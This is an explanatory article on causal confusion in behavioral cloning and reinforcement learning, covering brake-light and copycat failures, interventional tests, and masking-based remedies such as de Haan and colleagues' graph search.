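# Causal confusion in imitation learning and reinforcement learning, and what it shows about agents' causal models

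## Causes, correlates and tests by intervention

Causal confusion is a fault in which a machine-learning agent learns to rely on a feature of its surroundings that correlated with success during training but did not cause it. The agent then fails when that correlation no longer holds. For example, a car trained by imitation brakes only when its brake light is already on, or a game agent runs to where a coin used to be. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named the fault in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), though they mostly call it causal misidentification in the body of the paper.

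Failures like these don't by themselves show that an agent has no grasp of what causes what, though sometimes that may be true. A sailor who knows that barometers don't cause storms still uses a barometer to predict them, and when it breaks he will be misled just as badly as someone who thinks barometers cause storms.

### How the agents learn

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Here it is usually a neural network, and it often outputs a probability for each available action rather than a single action.

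Behavioral cloning produces a policy by copying an expert. Engineers collect records that pair what the expert observed (s) with what the expert did (a), then train a network to predict the action from the observation. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximize the average of log π(a | s) over the expert's records, where π(a | s) is the probability the network assigns to the recorded action. This formula doesn't include the expert's reasons. Behavioral cloning is a way to learn how an expert acts, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish from learning why the expert acts that way.

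Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The agent acts, the environment answers with a new observation and a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that rewards add up to more. Later rewards usually count for less. In the notation of Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the return from time t is

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps off is worth about 0.86 now.

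Many systems divide the work between two modules, which *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes as an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Since G(t) equals r(t) + γ G(t+1), the critic's estimate V for the present state ought to match the reward that just arrived plus γ times its estimate for the next state. Any gap between them,

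r(t) + γ V(next state) − V(present state),

is the temporal-difference error. A positive gap means that things went better than the critic had estimated, and training makes the actor likelier to repeat what it did. The critic is therefore a predictor too. It learns from the situations the actor happens to get into, and nothing stops its estimates from resting on something that merely accompanies reward.

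A reinforcement learner has one advantage over a cloner: it can try actions and observe what follows. This teaches it something about the effects of its own actions, but nothing about differences that its actions never produce. If the designers put the goal beside the same landmark in every level, no amount of trial and error will separate the two.

Problems arise under distribution shift, when the situations an agent meets in use differ from those it trained on. A cloned policy causes some of this shift itself because, as de Haan and colleagues point out, the expert's actions produced the training situations, while the imitator's own actions produce the situations it meets later. Other shifts occur because the world changes or an experimenter changes it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, treat many of these as interventions on the process that generates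 the agent's situation, such as moving an object or masking part of the input. They allow that some shifts can't be treated this way, for instance when the environment gains new variables or when the sample is a biased selection.

### A barometer and a storm

In the stock example in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes from Richard Jeffrey, atmospheric pressure falls, the mercury in a barometer drops, and a storm follows shortly afterwards. A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and contains no loops. In this graph, arrows run from pressure to mercury and from pressure to storm, but none joins mercury and storm. Mercury and storm are still correlated because pressure affects both. A common cause that produces such a correlation is called a confounder.

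Suppose pressure is low on 200 of 1,000 days. Because the barometer is imperfect, the mercury drops on 180 of those days and on 40 of the other 800. Storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the rest, whether or not the mercury drops. The 220 days with a drop then include 144 + 4 = 148 storms, so P(storm | drop) is about 0.67. The probability of a storm without a drop is about 0.12, so the barometer is a good forecasting tool.

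Now someone reaches in and pushes the mercury down by hand. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose notation has become standard, writes this as do(drop). An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, and on the graph this amounts to deleting every arrow that points into it. The two probabilities differ in a single term:

P(storm | drop) = Σ P(storm | pressure) × P(pressure | drop)

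P(storm | do(drop)) = Σ P(storm | pressure) × P(pressure)

where each sum runs over low and normal pressure. Seeing the mercury drop raises the chance of low pressure from 20% to 82%. Forcing it down leaves that chance at 20%, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.24, the same as on any day picked at random.

Setting a barometer's dial by hand tests whether the reading causes storms only if the setting is chosen independently of atmospheric pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the pressure before deciding where to set the dial. The dial then stays correlated with storms and looks like a cause. Choosing the setting with a randomizing device solves this problem. An intervention must also change the outcome, if at all, only through the variable it sets, which randomizing doesn't guarantee. For example, giving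 patients a useless drug may still help them through a placebo effect, because the act of giving it affects recovery independently of the drug itself.

In an interventional test on a trained agent, the experimenter changes one feature of the agent's situation, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the agent's behavior changes. If the experimenter erases an object from a video frame but leaves a gray smudge, the agent may be reacting to the smudge rather than to the object's absence.

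### Why held-out data cannot pick out the cause

Engineers normally check a trained predictor on held-out data, meaning records from the same source that they kept out of training. This works well for catching a network that has memorized its examples, but it is nearly useless for telling causes from correlates.

A harbor keeper hoists a warning flag whenever the clouds look dark. A camera films the keeper's window, with a barometer in the frame. Low pressure darkens the clouds and lowers the mercury. One imitator learns to hoist the flag for dark clouds, another for low mercury. If clouds and mercury agree in every frame, the imitators will get the same score, however many frames are added from the same window. If clouds and mercury agree only most of the time, the imitator that relies on the barometer may even score higher, since a barometer can be easier to read from an image than the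 sky. Something similar happened when de Haan and colleagues trained policies to imitate an expert at the video game Pong. The policy that could see its own previous action predicted held-out expert moves better than the one that couldn't, but scored lower in the game.

Held-out error can't identify the correct causal graph because it depends only on how often each observation goes with each action, and different graphs can produce the same frequencies. Suppose X and Z are correlated but become independent once Y is known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three structures fit this pattern equally well: X causes Y, which causes Z; Z causes Y, which causes X; or Y causes both X and Z. Even unlimited observational data would not be enough to tell them apart.

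The time stamps in an expert's records rule out some causal graphs, since effects don't precede their causes. Pearl proved that the probabilities determine the graph given the time order, no hidden common causes and some further conditions. One of those conditions is that every combination of values must have some chance of occurring, which is often not the case in control problems.

De Haan and colleagues ran into the difficulty in MountainCar, a toy problem in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. They measured how much information each variable gives about the expert's action. The two real causes gave 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the nuisance variable (an observed feature that correlates with the action without influencing it, here the previous action) gave 0.654, more than one of the causes. A standard causal discovery method then measures how much information each variable adds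 once the preceding state and action are known. The results were 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so the method would classify none of the three as a cause. The values are this low because the preceding state and action determine the car's present state, which therefore adds no information once they are known. De Haan and colleagues needed an intervention to identify the real causes of the expert's actions.

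### Three questions about one action

Back at the harbor, it is easy to run together three questions that need different evidence.

Suppose a keeper hoists a flag in bad weather, when the barometer is also low. We can test whether she is responding to the barometer by forcing its mercury down on a clear day. If she leaves the flag alone, the barometer was not among her reasons for hoisting it.

We can find out which features the trained policy responds to by pushing the mercury in the same way and watching the imitator. If the imitator raises its flag under a blue sky, its policy is responding to the mercury.

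We learn very little about what the imitator believes causes what from the fact that it hoists the flag. Someone who understood the weather perfectly but could see only the barometer would also hoist it, because low mercury is good evidence of a storm. Relying on a correlate is a mistake only where the correlation has broken down. A mistaken belief about causes would show up in other behavior, such as pushing the mercury up to keep the storm away.

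An agent's subjective causal model consists of the causal beliefs its choices express, whether or not they are true. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) formalizes this idea for a decision maker who can rank interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the sky is dark, do this, otherwise that." If her rankings satisfy certain axioms, there exist a causal model, a probability distribution over outside circumstances and a utility function such that she prefers one intervention to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The key step is to infer a causal belief from indifference. For example, she might have to choose between raising the mercury in a barometer and raising it while also preventing the storm. If she cares about the weather but is indifferent between the two, she believes that raising the mercury already prevents the storm.

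*Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) models a decision maker somewhat closer to a trained network, who sees a dataset before choosing and interprets it through a fixed graph of her own causal beliefs. Trained agents are harder to question. A driving policy outputs steering and braking, and nobody asks it to rank interventions on the dashboard. Even good answers would not reveal what happens inside the agent. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model, but Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that this leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

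The word "non-causal" is used in three ways. De Haan and colleagues apply it to the training procedure for cloned policies, which takes no account of how expert and environment affect each other. Others use it for a policy that relies on correlates, or for an agent whose model of the world contains only associations and no causes. Evidence for one of these does not by itself establish the others. For example, the same cloning objective that failed in MountainCar approached the expert's performance, given enough demonstrations, when random noise replaced the previous action in the input. The sailor who consults his barometer has a policy that relies on a correlate, but his model of the weather is correct.

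### Four explanations of a failure

Suppose engineers train a robot to drive to a charging dock. A red lamp above the dock lights up whenever the dock has power. The engineers then move the lamp to the far wall, and the robot drives there. This behavior has at least four possible explanations.

The robot may have learned only responses to cues, such as driving forward when a red light is ahead, which it can do without representing what driving there achieves. Levine gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the room cools, the thermostat keeps the air conditioner running, which lowers the temperature further.

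The agent may instead have *a mistaken causal model*, in which the lamp causes the power to flow. Levine gives the example of a pizza delivery drone that has an unobjectionable goal but sets the pizza down in traffic because its map is faulty.

The agent may instead have *a correct causal model and a different goal*. Its model correctly represents where the power comes from, but its goal is the lamp. As Levine remarks, agents trained on a reward often do not adopt that reward as their goal, especially when conditions in use differ from those in training.

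Finally, *the input may have been too unfamiliar* for the agent to act competently. A lamp on the far wall looks like nothing in its training, so the agent may have driven across the room by accident.

Each explanation's prediction depends on what the tester does to the lamp. In the last column, the tester switches the lamp on by hand above a dead dock, then switches it off and leaves the switch within the robot's reach.

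| Explanation | Lamp moved | Lamp removed | Lamp set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue responses only | Drives smoothly to the lamp | Wanders, or falls back on another cue | Drives up whenever the lamp is lit; has no use for the switch |
| Mistaken causal model | Drives to the lamp in order to charge | Passes up a working dock, or hunts for the lamp | Presses the switch in order to charge |
| Different goal | Drives to the lamp, past a dock it could use | Hunts for the lamp; ignores the dock unless it needs power to go on | Presses the switch even when it has no need of charge |
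| Unfamiliar input | Drives erratically, with no steady destination | Drives erratically if the bare dock looks strange | Acts normally while the scene looks as it did in training |

Moving the lamp is the easiest test to run but the least informative about causal models, because three of the four explanations in the table predict the same destination. If the agent drives steadily and competently toward the lamp from many starting points, unfamiliar input is a less likely explanation, but the agent could still be responding to a cue, using a mistaken model or pursuing a different goal.

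The switch is a more informative test, since a robot that has learned only to approach red lights has no reason to operate a switch it never met in training. To distinguish a mistaken model from a different goal, the tester can fill the battery first. A robot that wants power and thinks the lamp supplies it should then stay put, while one that wants the lamp should still go to it. This test assumes that the robot's goals are fairly simple, because a robot could want both a full battery and red lamps. Levine points out that many pairings of a model and a goal fit the same behavior, so behavior alone cannot identify both without further assumptions.

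The explanations can also be true together. A robot may follow the lamp out of habit and also drive worse because the room looks unfamiliar. The sensible control is to change something of about the same size that was never related to charging, such as a blue lamp on another wall. If the robot's driving also fails after that change, the room's unfamiliar look explains at least some of the failure, and the red lamp may have had little to do with it.

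## The brake light: imitators that mistake an effect for a cause

De Haan and colleagues introduce causal confusion with two imaginary cars, driven by identical networks trained to imitate the same expert. The first network receives a camera image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The second receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both networks fit the expert's records closely, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. De Haan and colleagues regard this pattern, in which more information leads to worse driving, as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

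Their causal graph explains where the correlation comes from. Arrows run from the state of the road and the expert's action one moment ago to every feature of the present image. The pedestrian is in the road because she was there a moment ago, and the light is on because the expert was already braking. Arrows also run to the expert's present action, but only from the image features that the expert responds to, which include the pedestrian but not the light. The previous moment is therefore a confounder, as air pressure was for the barometer and the storm. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the road hazard itself as the common cause, which is nearly equivalent because the hazard was already there a moment ago.

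Nuisance variables like the brake light occur wherever an agent's actions affect what it observes next. The light does no harm until the imitator is driving and its own braking determines whether the light is on.

### One hundred frames

Suppose a recording has 100 frames and the expert brakes in frames 41 to 50 because a pedestrian is crossing. The light in each frame reflects the pedal one frame earlier, so it is on in frames 42 to 51. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore 98% accurate. It errs only in frame 41, when the expert has started to brake but the light is still off, and in frame 51, when the expert has let go but the light is still on.

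The car starts out on the road with its brake light off, so the rule doesn't brake. The light then stays off in the next frame, and the car never brakes, even for pedestrians. A rule of never braking would make ten errors on the recording, but it would drive this car the same way.

Suppose a second rule brakes in response to the pedestrian, but detects her three frames late and registers her departure two frames late, which makes five errors. On the road, it brakes three frames late, or 0.3 seconds at ten frames a second, and then holds the brake until she has gone. It drives far better than the brake-light rule, but an engineer who picks the rule with the lower recorded error will pick the brake-light rule. More recordings of the same kind don't help, since over ten such drives the brake-light rule makes 20 errors and the pedestrian rule makes 50.

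A rule that detected the pedestrian perfectly would make no errors. This fits the general result in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that behavioral cloning can match the expert if there are no unobserved confounders, and may fail if there are. The brake-light case has none, because the pedestrian is in the image. But the perfect rule makes only two fewer errors per hundred frames than a rule that follows the light, and a small lamp in a fixed place is much easier to learn to read than a street. Robot policies with memory have reopened a dispute over whether the problem in such cases is better described as missing data.

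### Setting the light by hand

In the recording, the expert brakes in 9 of the 10 frames with the light on and in 1 of the 90 with it off. If a coin flip controlled the light instead, she would still drive on along an empty road with the light on and brake for a pedestrian with it off. The probability that she brakes would be 10% under both do(light on) and do(light off), so the light does not cause her braking.

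The same switch has a different effect when the imitator is driving. If someone turns the light on when the road is empty, the car brakes. If the light is then reconnected to its normal circuit, the car keeps braking, because braking keeps the light on. If someone turns the light off when a pedestrian is ahead, the car doesn't slow down.

De Haan and colleagues prove a general version of the first test. If a learner's probabilities for each action match the expert's under every possible setting of the observed features, then, given their assumptions, the same features must have arrows into the action in both graphs. Setting the features by hand cuts every arrow into them, so the previous moment can no longer link a feature to the action. Any dependence that remains must come from a direct arrow. The main assumption, called faithfulness, is that every arrow shows up as a statistical dependence.

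The imitator's reaction to the switch tells us only which input its output depends on.

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports a test of this sort on cloned policies for the video game Pong. A policy trained on ordinary screens played badly when the researchers covered the score display, which has no bearing on where to move the paddle. But a policy trained with the display covered coped well when the score appeared for the first time. Reliance on the score is therefore a better explanation for the first policy's poor play than the unfamiliarity of the covered display alone.

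### Five tasks with the previous action in view

The driving story is an illustration. De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on five standard tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it was easy to produce demonstrations and to query the experts.

In the confounded version of each task, the imitator also received the expert's previous action. For MountainCar and Hopper, this was an extra entry in the list of numbers describing the state. For the Atari games, it was a small number printed on the screen. In the control version, random noise replaced the extra entry, and the Atari screens were left unchanged. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. The previous action works like the brake light because experts in these tasks often repeat their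 last action.

All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out expert data, but their rewards in play differed widely. As the number of demonstrations grew, the control policies approached the expert's reward, while the confounded ones needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy even had the lower validation loss. Because the networks and demonstrations matched, neither a weak network nor poor demonstrations can explain the gap in reward.

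The damage varies between setups, though. *Object-Aware Regularization* repeated the comparison on 27 Atari games, with a single frame as input and demonstrations from another source. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, cloned policies averaged 82.0% on the plain screens and 73.2% with the previous action printed on them. In Pong the score fell only from 3.7 to 3.2, and in a few games it was higher with the action printed. Plain screens also contain nuisance variables, such as the scoreboard, so the control condition is not free of confusion either.

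That work also followed one Pong policy through training, with five expert games held back for validation. Validation accuracy did not track the game score, so engineers couldn't have used it to decide when to stop training.

### One network for every graph

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy with two stages. The first stage trains a policy for every candidate graph. Each of the n features may or may not influence the expert, so there are 2ⁿ candidates. MountainCar has three features (position, velocity and previous action) and therefore eight graphs.

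Training eight networks would be feasible, but training a billion would not, so a single network does the work of all of them. At each training step the computer draws a mask G, a string of n ones and zeros, with all 2ⁿ strings equally likely. It multiplies the features X by the mask, which blanks those with a zero, and gives the network both the blanked features and the mask. Training then minimizes the average over masks of

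ℓ( f([X ⊙ G, G]), A )

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, A is the expert's action and ℓ is the prediction error. Because the network receives G, it can distinguish a blanked feature from one that happens to equal zero. After training, fixing G = (1, 1, 0) gives a policy that uses position and velocity and ignores the previous action.

The second stage picks a mask. This requires evidence from outside the recorded data, for the reasons the 100 frames illustrate. In one version of the search, the computer draws a mask, runs the corresponding policy for one episode, and records the total reward. It then fits a linear model in which each feature included in the mask adds a fixed amount to the total reward, and uses the model to favor masks with higher predicted reward in later draws.

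Suppose that in four MountainCar episodes, the policy's return is −140 with position and velocity, −190 with those two and the previous action, and −200 with either position or velocity alone. A linear fit to these returns gives weights of +60 for position, +60 for velocity and −50 for the previous action. The next mask includes a feature with probability σ(w/τ), where w is the feature's weight, τ is a constant that controls how much the search explores, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With τ = 20, the probability is 95% for position and 8% for the previous action. The search finally returns the most probable mask.

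The linear model makes large problems manageable, since it needs one weight per feature instead of one score per graph. But it can't capture the effect of a feature that helps only in combination with another. De Haan and colleagues consider the simplification sensible because the search returns a single best mask anyway.

The other version of the search uses the expert's answers to new questions. A mixture of the masked policies runs in the environment and collects situations. The expert says what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most, and each mask is scored by how well its policy predicts those answers. Situations where all the policies give the same action would not help distinguish the masks. In the driving example, the useful question is what to do when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, a combination that appears in just one frame of the recording.

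Both versions need features that separate causes from nuisances, and raw pixels don't separate them. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them, with a training penalty that encourages the numbers to vary independently. The lists had 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Even 30 numbers allow about a billion masks. The compression itself lowered the reward somewhat, so the fair comparison is with a control policy that uses the same compressed images.

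### What the search recovered

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by returns came close to the control policies' reward after tens of episodes. De Haan and colleagues compared it with three existing methods. DAgger lets the imitator act, collects the expert's choice of action for the situations the imitator reached, and adds those choices to the training data. Dropout trains the same masked network with features blanked at random, then runs it with a mask of all ones so that it uses every feature. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a second network to distinguish the imitator's behavior from the expert's, and trains the imitator by trial and error until the two are hard to tell apart.

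| Method | Outside evidence | MountainCar and Hopper | Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by returns | Tens of episodes | Close to the control | Better in all three; level with the control in Pong and UpNDown |
| Search by expert queries | A small number of answers | Closes part of the gap | Ineffective |
| DAgger | Hundreds of answers for MountainCar, tens of thousands for Hopper | Reaches similar rewards | No result |
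| Dropout | None | Helps, but clearly less than the search | Helps only in UpNDown |
| GAIL | About 1,500 episodes for Hopper | Matches the search by returns on Hopper; not run on MountainCar | No better than chance |

On Hopper, GAIL's learning curves with and without the previous action did not differ significantly. This is probably because GAIL evaluates the imitator on the behavior the imitator itself produces. A car that never brakes is easy to tell apart from the expert's, even if its rule fits the expert's recorded frames well.

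De Haan and colleagues also checked whether the winning masks were correct. On MountainCar and Hopper, the masks kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. Pong needed an indirect check, because nobody knows in advance what each of the 30 numbers stands for. The researchers compressed a frame, replaced every number that the search had labeled a nuisance with a random value, and rebuilt the image. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the printed digit changed or became unreadable. Using a random mask of equal size instead changed the ball and paddles too.

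"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tests how much its method depends on separate features by applying a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three numbers, so that each new number mixes position, velocity and previous action. No mask can then remove the previous action alone. After 30 episodes of search by returns, the average reward was −137 with separate features and −145 with mixed ones. After 20 expert queries, it was −140 with separate features and −165 with mixed ones. MountainCar deducts one point per step, so mixing the features added about 8 steps per episode with search by returns and 25 with expert queries. This is a modest loss in a problem with three variables, and the figures have no error bars.

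The method looks weakest on images. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* rebuilt it for Atari, because the public code covers only MountainCar. With a fixed β-VAE, the rebuilt version's policies predicted the expert's actions no better than chance, and they improved only when the β-VAE was also trained to predict actions. Even then, 100 episodes of search brought only a slight improvement. The paper's own method did better without any search. It blanks whole objects at random during training, such as every part of the image that looks like a score display, and it raised the average over the 27 games with printed actions from 73.2% to 105.6%. The rebuilt version may differ from the original in important ways, but the method's Atari results still deserve less weight than those on MountainCar and Hopper.

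### The graph describes the expert

The cloning objective takes no account of causal structure, so in de Haan and colleagues' method the causal information comes entirely from the interventions in the second stage, through returns or an expert's answers. They also tried starting the search from masks that fitted the demonstrations well instead of from all masks equally. This helped in the early episodes on MountainCar and made almost no difference elsewhere, so nearly all of the method's success came from the interventions.

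The resulting graph only has arrows from features to the expert's action. It has no arrow from the brake to the car's speed, or from a moving car to an injured pedestrian. A policy with the correct mask responds to what the expert responds to, but it could do so without representing what braking achieves. For the same reason, a policy that relies on the brake light need not falsely represent the light as stopping the car.

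The search by returns finds the mask whose policy gets the highest return, which isn't the same as identifying what causes the expert's actions. Suppose an expert always slows down beside a certain billboard out of habit. Masks that hide the billboard might well produce faster driving, and the search would then label the billboard a nuisance even though it influences her. The version that queries the expert would keep the billboard. The two versions agree when everything the expert responds to is useful for the task, which is roughly true of agents trained to maximize reward.

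The masks help test one of the four explanations of failure. A policy may perform badly when an input is blanked because it was never trained on blanked inputs, but this network was trained on them throughout. Unfamiliarity with blanks therefore can't explain why its reward depends so heavily on which features are masked. When hiding the previous action raises the reward, the earlier failure came from relying on that action. Learned responses to cues are enough to explain this reliance. The experiments give no reason to think these policies have a mistaken causal model or a goal of their own, though they weren't designed to look for either.

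### Choosing where the expert starts

Querying experts is expensive, and letting half-trained policies drive is dangerous. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both by intervening only on how each demonstration begins.

Engineers can usually choose a system's starting state. Suppose they place the pedestrian at a random distance at the start of every drive. That distance affects the image of the pedestrian in the first frame and the expert's next few actions, but it doesn't affect the brake light in the first frame, because no braking has happened yet. For each feature of the first observation, the method therefore tests whether any variable in the starting state is statistically related to both that feature and one of the expert's early actions. If none is, it masks the feature throughout training. This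 test would be useless in later frames, because by then almost all the variables share common causes.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the method almost surely never masks a feature that the expert uses. It may leave some nuisance features unmasked, but using random starting states never leaves more unmasked than using natural ones, and sometimes leaves fewer. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert responds only to features that reflect the underlying state, and does so within a fixed number of steps.

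Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks that displayed the previous action. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, a square in the corner of the image shifted between green and red according to the last push. The method found and masked the number that encoded the square's color, and the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. In Reacher, where a moving red dot marked the previous action of a two-jointed arm, the method did much better than ordinary cloning but worse than training with the dot covered by hand. They attributed this shortfall to imperfect separation of the features. The method also requires some control over how people collect the demonstrations, so it is less useful to an engineer working with someone else's recordings.

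### Causal imitation in 2026

*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) trains a network to learn a mask from the ordinary cloning error while it learns to act, without any interventions. The weights in each row of the mask must add up to a fixed total, so giving more weight to one feature leaves less for the others, and features that repeat the useful ones with added noise tend to get less weight. This works well against distractors such as stray blocks or a differently colored table. It offers no protection in the 100-frame drive, where the brake light predicts the expert's actions better than a blurry view of the cause does, so the mask would favor the light.

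Other methods deal with causes that the imitator can't observe. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, ask what the expert would do if someone set the observed state s by hand while a hidden variable u, such as the slipperiness of the road, kept its usual distribution. Cloning answers a different question, and the difference lies in the same term as it did for the barometer:

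P(action | s) = Σ P(action | s, u) × P(u | s)

P(action | do(s)) = Σ P(action | s, u) × P(u)

Suppose the road is icy in 60% of all recorded frames but in only 5% of those at high speed, because experts slow down on ice. At high speed, an expert brakes only if there is ice. A clone that observes only speed learns not to brake at high speed, because not braking is right in 95% of those frames. But if the speed were set to high regardless of ice, the expert would brake 60% of the time. Bo and Ghassami recover this 60% rate from recorded data alone, using noisy measurements of the hidden variable, such as wheel slip, if certain conditions hold. They accept that ordinary cloning is often the sensible choice when conditions in use match those in training.

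In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026), a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in a wind that pushes it and disturbs its compass. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only the compass. After the wind pattern changed, four standard imitation methods that used the compass succeeded in 0% of attempts in the medium maze. Without the compass, the same methods succeeded in 74% to 91% of attempts, compared with 88% for the expert. Three of the four were also compared during training, under the original wind, and their returns were similar with and without the compass. The advantage of leaving out the compass shrinks in harder tasks. For a humanoid robot in a large maze, plain cloning succeeded 5% of the time, causal cloning 8% and the expert 7%. The causal method also needs a causal diagram of the task from the start, so it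 doesn't have to discover that the compass is misleading.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an interventional test on real two-armed robots in *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule*. A person who demonstrates a sorting task has to move the arms in some order, even if the task doesn't require that order, and an imitator may learn to time one arm by the other. More demonstrations in the same order can't show whether the order matters. In four public collections of demonstrations, Hu and colleagues found 266 tasks whose timing could vary, but only 9 of them included more than one schedule.

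To test a policy trained on demonstrations where both arms started together, Hu and colleagues held one arm still for 4 seconds during a task in which the arms work independently. The other arm finished 2.56 seconds late. When they retimed the recorded movements into many permissible schedules and trained the same model on those, the delay fell to 0.25 seconds. The recordings alone couldn't show which movements had to happen in a particular order, so the AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote programs for each task to determine this.

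A policy could pass this test by ignoring the other arm, so they also tried a task in which one arm has to open a drawer before the other puts something in. They closed the drawer just before the object went in. The policy trained on retimed movements waited in all 50 trials, whereas one trained on a single fixed order tried to insert the object anyway in 98% of them. The second policy had never had a reason to wait at the drawer during training, so it may have failed as much because the situation was unfamiliar as because it relied on the wrong cue.

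## Policies that repeat their own past actions

De Haan and colleagues deliberately added the previous action to their imitators' observations, but this is usually unnecessary because the observations already reveal it. Engineers often give imitators several recent camera frames, since a single frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is going or that a child has just disappeared behind a van. Those frames also show what the expert was doing. For example, if the view hasn't changed for half a second, the expert was standing still.

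Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. In their example, an expert waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts the expert correctly at every instant except when she switches from brake to throttle. But when the policy is driving, its previous action at the red light was to brake, so it keeps braking and never moves off.

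Wen and colleagues expect the problem wherever an expert's actions change little from one step to the next and are easy to infer from past observations. Both conditions are normal in driving. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 100 hours of expert driving in the CARLA simulator, the squared difference between successive actions was below 0.001 in 68.8% of steps.

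An engineer can cover a brake light without losing useful information, but hiding past frames makes a policy drive worse. Chuang and colleagues' cloned driving policies finished 37.6 of 100 drives in regular traffic when they saw only the current frame, and 67.1 when they also saw six past frames. The pixels that reveal the last action also show how the traffic is moving, so no mask can hide the action without hiding that motion too.

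### Predicting an action from the nine before it

Wen and colleagues tested for copycat policies on six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The experts had learned by reinforcement learning with full information. The imitators saw only the joint positions in the current and previous frames, so they had to infer velocities from the difference.

The researchers then trained a small separate network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions, without any observations. On Hopper, this network's mean squared error was 8.60 × 10⁻³ for the expert and 1.07 × 10⁻³ for the imitator, about eight times lower. The imitator's error was about three times lower than the expert's on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and 38 times lower on Humanoid. The imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's on all six tasks.

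Imitators also tended to do worse on tasks with a larger gap. The imitator earned 11% of the expert's reward on Humanoid and 61% on HalfCheetah. This correlation is based on six data points, from robots that differ in many other ways.

Some of the failures were easy to see. A two-legged Walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some Half-Cheetahs never started moving.

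Action predictability is only an observational measure, though, and factors other than copying past actions can raise it. A robot that is lying on the floor or standing still gets nearly the same observation at every step, so it produces nearly the same action, whatever caused the failure. Low reward can therefore cause high predictability as well as result from it. Training on squared error also raises predictability, because the imitator learns an average action, which smooths out any randomness in the expert's behavior.

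Unfamiliar input could also explain why a HalfCheetah agent stays still. The demonstrations contained only 1,000 steps, so they can't have included many starts from rest. The agent may be repeating its past actions, or it may have had too few examples to learn how to start moving.

### Cars that stay stopped

Researchers have most often reported severe copycat behavior in driving, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021). Wang, Devin and colleagues came across it while testing something else in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019). They used behavioral cloning to train a driving policy for the game *Grand Theft Auto V* on a dashboard view and an overhead sketch of nearby cars and pedestrians. In one version, they also drew the car's own recent positions on the sketch.

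The added history improved prediction on withheld expert data, lowering what Wang and colleagues call perplexity from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better). But driving got worse. The average distance driven between interventions fell from 268.95 to 144.92, and collisions per 100 meters rose from 3.38 to 6.49. Collision counts varied widely, but the distance between interventions also fell, from 235.85 to 96.70, when the sketch kept north at the top instead of turning with the car.

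Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the expert's data distribution. It can't be ordinary overfitting, because the history helped on data that the network hadn't seen in training. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, ruled out ordinary overfitting more firmly by training simulated robot arms on an endless stream of new demonstrations. History again lowered the prediction error but could still make the robots worse at their task. They leave open whether the policies were copying their past actions or whether longer inputs are just more likely to contain something unfamiliar. *BPP* (2026) addresses the same dispute for diffusion policies with long histories.

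The best-known driving failure of this kind is the inertia problem, which Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) describe in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their cloned policy, tested in the CARLA simulator, received one image and the car's current speed. It received no past frames, but speed roughly indicates what a car has just been doing. In the training data, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped a moment later, so low speed predicts no throttle. As a result, the policy stops too often and has trouble starting again.

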